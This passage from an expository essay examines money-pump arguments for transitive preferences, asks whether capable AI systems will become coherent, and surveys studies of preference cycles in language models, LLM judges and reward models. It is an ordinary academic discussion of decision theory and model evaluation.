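The reader then changed the first choice so that taking A costs a penny. An agent with foresight pays, because losing one penny is better than losing two. Yet if A were free and no offers followed, it would sometimes choose C. It therefore pays to avoid the later offers, even though they only add to its options after taking C. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but he pointed out that the agent never settles for something it likes less than another available option. Mr. S. in the Upfront Money Pump does, because he pays for a contract he could have kept by refusing every offer, whereas nobody offers this agent A for free.

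One argument for keeping transitivity is that paying to avoid options is close enough to being exploited. One objection is that people often pay to avoid options in negotiations. A union leader, for example, may want her members to forbid her to accept less than a certain wage. But she limits her options to influence the employer, whereas an agent with intransitive preferences limits its options to stop itself from making two purchases.

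The version without foresight may matter more for predictions about AI. Thornley said he had become less convinced that we can assume advanced agents will know in advance what trades they will face. Real agents often don't, and if advanced agents don't either, even a very intelligent one could lose the two pennies. Thornley conceded that this may be a reason to expect transitive preferences.

However, the agent could stop losing money without changing its preferences. Suppose it follows Thornley's policy after turning down A. It then refuses to pay for B, which it likes less than A, and ends up with C. It has acted against its preference for B over C but kept its money. Training that punishes only the loss could produce this habit instead of a transitive ranking.

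Training or self-modification might instead make an agent's preferences complete. *Why not subagents* (2023) argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose an agent holds a Boston trip that costs a dollar and can swap it for an Austin trip, then swap that for a free Boston trip. If it moves only to options it prefers to what it has, it will never accept Austin and will miss the free Boston trip. Committing to both swaps would get it there. Thornley objects that this kind of argument considers only agents that compare each offer with what they currently hold. An agent that looks ahead can accept Austin as a step towards the free Boston trip while its preferences remain incomplete.

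Another suggestion in the comments was that an agent with gaps in its preferences but transitive strict preferences might behave as if it chose a utility function at random before each game and then kept to it. Thornley found this plausible. Such an agent would look transitive within any one game, and its gaps would show up only as differences in its behavior between games.

### Whether removing cycles is worth the cost

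The prediction also assumes that capable systems will avoid exploitation. The philosopher Adam Bales questioned this assumption in 2023. He acknowledges the money-pump arguments for transitivity, but doubts that competition and training would remove every exploitable preference.

Bales's first piece of evidence is that some successful institutions are exploitable. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every director's preferences are transitive. Yet boards survive in fierce competition, so either their cycles do little harm or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Greater intelligence may not make preferences more consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, and an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

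He also thinks the benefits of removing a cycle are easy to overestimate. To exploit a cycle, someone must know about it and be able to supply the right options. Someone that determined could probably take advantage of the agent in another way, such as by lying to it, which transitive preferences would not prevent. The effort spent on removing cycles could have gone into making the agent better at detecting lies.

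Bales's most interesting objection concerns self-modification. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor that differs only in preferring A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to swap C for A, which makes things worse by the original system's standards. Reversing either of the other preferences would create the same problem with a different pair. The original system might still make the change if it expected to lose more by trading round the cycle. But it isn't obvious that a system with a cycle would want to get rid of it, contrary to what Omohundro's argument suggests. *AI prediction case study 5* makes the more general point that even if inconsistent agents are exploitable, it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become consistent.

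Bales still makes a weaker prediction, that the prospect of exploitation will push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts similarly describes some pressure towards consistency but denies that advanced systems must satisfy the axioms.

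We don't know how strong this pressure toward consistency is. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) identifies three ways it could operate: agents may reform themselves, their makers may reform them, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans consistent, but adds that machines may be much easier to reform.

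Even strong pressure towards consistency would help us predict little if every pattern of behaviour could count as consistent. Because of this emptiness problem, Bales concludes that we must know something about what AI systems will want before we can use the theory to predict what they will do.

Grace answers that the pressure acts on what is going on inside an agent, not on how an observer could describe it. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. If the program wants a good membership and low costs, but weighs them differently in different comparisons, it is losing money it cares about, and it or its makers have a reason to correct it. This is so even though an observer could suppose that the program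 wanted exactly this sequence. Grace's answer depends on the program having preferences that we could in principle find inside it, and she admits that it isn't always clear what these would be.

### What follows from each justification

If transitivity needs no argument, it presumably applies to any agent with preferences, whatever the agent is made of. But we shouldn't expect machines to comply just because the norm is obvious to us. Savage noticed a cycle in his preferences, felt uncomfortable and reversed one of them. A program that never compares its choices, or compares them but has no tendency to revise them, could keep its cycle forever. The norm also doesn't require designers to build rational agents, just as the rules of arithmetic don't require them to build calculators. And if we adopt Gilboa's test, an artificial agent that understood the case against its cycle and didn't want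 to change wouldn't be irrational.

The argument from the meaning of "better" shows that a machine that always preferred the better option would have transitive preferences, but we can't assume that a capable machine will prefer what is better. The argument is more useful if we replace what is better with what the machine's owner wants. Suppose the owner has a complete and transitive ranking without ties and wants an assistant to follow it. If the assistant's preferences form a cycle, at least one of them must conflict with the owner's, even if nobody exploits the cycle. This gives designers a reason to remove the cycle, though not by reversing whichever preference is easiest to change. If the owner is Baumann's Fred, whose preferences about lunch are cyclic, a transitive assistant will sometimes order a meal he likes less than another.

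On Davidson's view, transitivity is part of what makes something a set of preferences, so a system whose choices form cycles everywhere has no preferences at all, rather than irrational ones. Grace similarly suggests that such a system may have only separate rules, such as "given X and Y, choose X", which imply nothing about other pairs. Agents with preferences would then be mostly transitive almost by definition. But we couldn't infer that every capable machine will be transitive, since a system without preferences in this sense might still write software or run a factory. The view also allows for an isolated cycle like Mr. S.'s in a system whose other preferences make sense.

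If intransitive preferences are bad only because they lead to losses, how much they matter depends on which offers an agent meets and how well it foresees them. Mr. S.'s one chance in 10,000 of losing $20 was an expected loss of a fifth of a cent. A purchasing program that ran the same risk on each of a million transactions a day would lose an average of $2,000 a day. Software is also easier to exploit in some ways, because someone who obtained a copy could search it for preference cycles and exploit them in every other copy. But *On Money-Pump Arguments* observes that the exploiter's offers must match what the agent actually values, and that anyone who controlled how an agent interpreted its offers could exploit it even if its preferences were transitive.

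Foresight saves an agent with cyclic preferences from the standard money pump but makes it pay in the Upfront Money Pump. An agent with a gap between A and C needs foresight to be sure of keeping its two pennies. Predicting what training will do therefore requires knowing whether the system plans ahead and which series of offers it met in training, not just whether a money pump is possible.

Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on these details, because he counts preferences as irrational if they would lead to exploitation in even one possible situation. But that only supports the claim that artificial agents ought to have transitive preferences, not that they will. A situation that never arises can't affect a system's training or give a competitor an advantage.

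If transitivity isn't a general requirement of rationality, designers can decide case by case whether an agent's preferences should be transitive. They may still want transitivity for practical reasons, such as preventing whoever sets the order of a program's comparisons from controlling what it chooses. They may also prefer to do without completeness. *On Money-Pump Arguments* mentions that some partial solutions to the problem of keeping AI systems willing to be shut down deliberately give those systems incomplete preferences.

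Designers who choose intransitive or incomplete preferences for an agent also have to make those preferences last. According to Arbital, it might be possible to build an inconsistent agent if this were useful for safety, but it would be difficult because both training and the agent's own attempts to improve itself could remove the inconsistency. Arbital also advises against relying on an advanced agent to become consistent, unless there are further safeguards in case it doesn't.

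## Transitivity as a test and a modelling assumption for language models

If the arguments about capable agents are right, preference cycles should become rarer as AI systems improve. Researchers have begun to check this in language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers also rely on transitivity when they train these models, because the usual method gives every answer a single score.

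### Asking a model to choose

To test whether a language model's preferences are transitive, researchers give it pairs of options and record which it picks. The model may answer the same question differently each time, so they ask many times or look up the probability it assigns to each reply. They also have to vary the order of the options. If they always list A before B, B before C, and A before C, a model that always picks the first option will seem to have transitive preferences, even though it ignores what the options are.

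In 2025 Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles. Three of the sets came from Tversky's 1969 experiment. Each pair of gambles appeared in both orders and in six formats, which differed in how the prize was written and whether the chance of winning was a fraction or a percentage. With ten random seeds for each question, the models made 60,000 choices in total. They answered each question separately and could not reason before answering.

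To separate noise from cycles, Song and colleagues used the two statistical tests that researchers apply to people: weak stochastic transitivity, and the test that allows for a changing mixture of transitive rankings. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the model's choices are if the test's condition holds with how probable they are if any pattern is allowed. They counted a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence of a violation, one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the condition, and anything in between as inconclusive.

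Only 11 of the 600 factors indicated a violation, ten of them of the mixture test. All 11 came from versions that Meta had tuned for conversation or following instructions, and seven came from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question combined percentages with dollar signs. A dollar sign shouldn't affect which gamble is better, so the format of the question may be partly responsible.

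The low number of violations doesn't show that the models had rankings. A model that always picks the gamble presented first will pick each gamble half the time once we pool both orders, so it passes both tests.

Song and colleagues give several reasons for using the axiom. One is that we can check whether choices between gambles are consistent with each other, even though nobody can mark a single choice as correct or incorrect. They also mention the money pump, and they suggest that people who work with an AI system need to know how consistent it is. They don't claim that the models reason as people do.

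### Whether cycles disappear in more capable models

The best-known evidence that language models have transitive preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times in each order and combined the answers. They picked sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. Cycles became much less likely as models did better on a broad exam. The probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers.

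Some later studies agree. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for choices among portfolios. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and the rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the models' other choices. But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and how the models behave.

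Mazeika and colleagues required the models to choose, which makes indifference hard to tell apart from a preferential gap. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed answer as indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities more accurate. The fixed answer is good evidence that GPT-4o had no preference at $3,000, but it could have had a preferential gap instead of being indifferent. The other amounts don't settle this, because such large changes can create a preference in either case. Adding one dollar to the $3,000 would be a better test, because it should create a preference if GPT-4o was indifferent, but might not if it had a preferential gap.

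Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. They took outcomes from the same study and made each one progressively better or worse. If a model prefers a cleaner river to a new library, and an even cleaner river to the cleaner one, it should prefer the even cleaner river to the library. They built 100 such series of seven versions and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. The table shows how frequently a model chose better versions at least as often as worse ones throughout a series.

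| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. But the test is so strict that a drop from ten choices out of 20 to nine, which could be noise, is enough to fail a series. A drop indicates a cycle only if the model goes from preferring the original version to preferring the other outcome, while still ranking the improved version above the original. The results therefore show that these models are less predictable than Mazeika and colleagues suggested, but they don't measure how often the models' preferences form cycles.

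A model can also have a transitive ranking without having consistent preferences in a stronger sense. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, for example, should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the vase for the lamp. If a model said $4 instead, it would still rank the lamp above the vase, so the inconsistency needn't involve a cycle.

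### How averaging can hide cycles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in moral judgments. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The two wrongs in each pair violated different principles, such as loyalty and fairness. They used six groups of descriptions, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each group in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

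Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each set fitted a single ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time. Only eight sets did, six of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or changed which triples violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

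When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test, with nearly identical rankings. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averages but on none of its 12 individual sets. An invented example with two wordings of a question shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
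| First wording | 90% | 90% | 30% | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Second wording | 40% | 40% | 90% | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 60% | A ≻ B ≻ C |

Under each wording, the model's choices form a cycle that no mixture of transitive rankings could explain. The averages across the two wordings pass both tests, but the ranking based on those averages doesn't describe the model's choices under either wording.

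If a model picks the first option because it has no preference, averaging over both orders correctly removes the apparent preference. But we should look at each order separately before combining them. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over orders, which could explain some of their low cycle rates, though probably not the whole decline in those rates as models become more capable. Wasson and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the first word of each answer and ran the models without reasoning, so the same models might do better if allowed to reason.

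Even if cycles become rarer, this doesn't confirm the explanation given by Omohundro and others, because a model that understands the options better may give more consistent answers even if nobody has ever exploited its cycles.

### One model with several rankings

A model learns from the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another, so its answers might combine several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven openly available models. The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four prompts.

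The answers were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise would allow, even when the prompt and order were fixed. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings, each applying some of the time. This model usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, and it did best on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

Their measure of inconsistency is stricter than a test for cycles. To count as consistent, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, violates this condition without having a cycle. Having several rankings also doesn't explain every case of inconsistency. The analysis found only one ranking in Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, yet those answers were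 still more inconsistent than noise would allow.

A model with several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values either. One version of DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver's population is a matter of fact, so the conflicting rankings show confusion rather than a difference of opinion.

### When models judge other models

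Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because human judges are slow and expensive. A common method compares every model with the same baseline model and ranks them by how often they win. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the ranking depends on the baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's:

| Baseline | Ranking from best to worst |
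|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

Whoever chooses the baseline can put any of the three models at the top.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as judge were intransitive for 4% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and the rate was highest when the models were similarly good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive for 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the rate expected from coin tosses, and the order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96%. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when reversing the answers did not change its verdicts, so order was not the only cause.

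When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they tested. The rankings still depended on the baseline: when they used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Inconsistencies that fall short of a cycle can cause this. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models therefore tie when either is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is.

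Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting one score per model to the results. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more intransitive verdicts. Ajayi and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made models more consistent. The two studies used different tasks and models, so we can't assume that reasoning always helps.

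More recent judges also produce cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *ELSPR* (2025) treats such judgments as faults and filters them out of the data used to train judges.

### Why one score per answer rules out cycles

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

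P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

This is more than one half exactly when r(A) > r(B). *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the formula therefore can't represent a cycle, since r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C).

Suppose people's rankings of three answers divide as in Condorcet's paradox, so that two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. By the formula, the odds of preferring A to B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), so the odds multiply along a chain. If they are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 4 to 1 for A over C, so 80% of people should prefer A to C, but only a third do.

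If each pair is compared equally often, the reward model fits the data best when it gives all three answers the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, although nobody in the example is indifferent between any two answers. Someone who looked only at the scores would not know there was a cycle.

### Learning without a single score

One alternative is to add something to the scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Another is to do without scores altogether. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two ways of answering, called policies, each of which tries to produce the answer that people prefer. A policy can mix several answers with different probabilities. The goal is a policy π* that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

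π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

In the example with three answers, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives C. But a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent, as in rock, paper, scissors. If A beat everything else, the best policy would be to always give A.

The same idea applies to Mr. S. The best policy gives him each of his three jobs with a probability of one-third and never gives him the full professorship with a $20 fee, because the version without the fee does better overall. This improves on Schwartz's rule, which allowed him to pay the fee, but he still prefers another job to whichever one he gets.

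In practice, these methods also penalise a policy for moving too far from the original model. Training can still be difficult, because a policy that always moves towards whatever beats it may cycle from A to C to B and back to A. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is one attempt to make training converge, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is another method that doesn't assume transitive preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

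Whether these methods are worth using depends on why the comparisons form a cycle. If people really disagree, mixing answers gives some weight to each group, but it might be better to find out which group a user belongs to. If the cycle comes from tired or careless raters, a method that represents it preserves their mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human feedback isn't necessarily transitive. That is a good reason not to assume transitivity, but it doesn't follow that we should preserve every cycle in the data.

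### What a failed test shows

A cycle in a language model's answers could mean that the model is irrational, that the measurement is unstable, that the answers combine several views, or that the model has no preferences at all. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to change the test and see what happens to the cycle.

If a cycle disappears or reverses when we change the order or wording, the measurement is probably unstable. This seems to largely explain many of Wasson and colleagues' results. If the answers fall into a few rankings that also predict new choices, the model may be combining several views. If cycles appear everywhere and the model mostly responds to position, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did when judging answers, Davidson would have doubted that the model had any preferences to criticise.

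To call a model irrational, we would need a cycle that survives these checks, in a model whose other choices make sense. We would also have to describe the options properly, since there might be a good reason, like Maurice's, to treat an option differently when the alternative changes. We could also show the model its three choices together and ask whether it would change one. Song and colleagues deliberately asked every question separately, so the models never saw their choices together. But a model that tends to agree with its users might give up any choice they questioned, so we should also test it with a false rule, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people.

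A cycle can reveal an error whether or not the model has preferences. If a model's verdicts are supposed to report which answers are better, and "better" is transitive, a cycle guarantees that at least one verdict is wrong. The same is true if a model's answers imply that Denver is larger than Detroit, Detroit larger than Boston, and Boston larger than Denver.

### Transitivity without expected utility theory

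In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against using expected utility theory as the standard for AI. They observe that AI safety researchers have often assumed that advanced systems will comply with the theory, even though humans often don't, and that any way of making them safe must therefore be compatible with it. They reply that we can design systems whose preferences are "locally coherent" but don't fit any utility function. For example, a program might rank translations of a letter consistently without any preferences about how the world should go.

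They also think preferences are the wrong target. A system with a narrow task should follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. This helps with Baumann's Fred, because a good assistant could point out the cycle in his lunch preferences and ask what he wants today.

This is a strong case against demanding one ranking of everything, but a weaker one against transitivity. A system that is coherent within each task but doesn't compare outcomes across tasks seems to violate completeness instead. The translation program would still be a poor tool if its preferences among three translations formed a cycle.

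So we can keep transitivity as a check on reliability without accepting the rest of the theory, much as a cycle among Davidson's three rods would make us suspect how we measured them. Ajayi and colleagues make a similar point about trust. If we can't use a system's choices in one situation to predict its choices in a related one, we can't rely on it in situations we haven't tested. The check is also easy to run because it needs no correct answers for comparison.

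Passing the check shows much less than failing it. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive but often wrong, which is also a reason for caution about training models to pass. Song and colleagues leave open whether developers should enforce transitivity, because it is a demanding constraint. With five options, only about 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and about 5% satisfy the mixture test. They worry that enforcing it could make a system inflexible. A developer who removes a judge's cycles should also check its verdicts against those of careful people, in case it has become consistent by relying on something simple like length.
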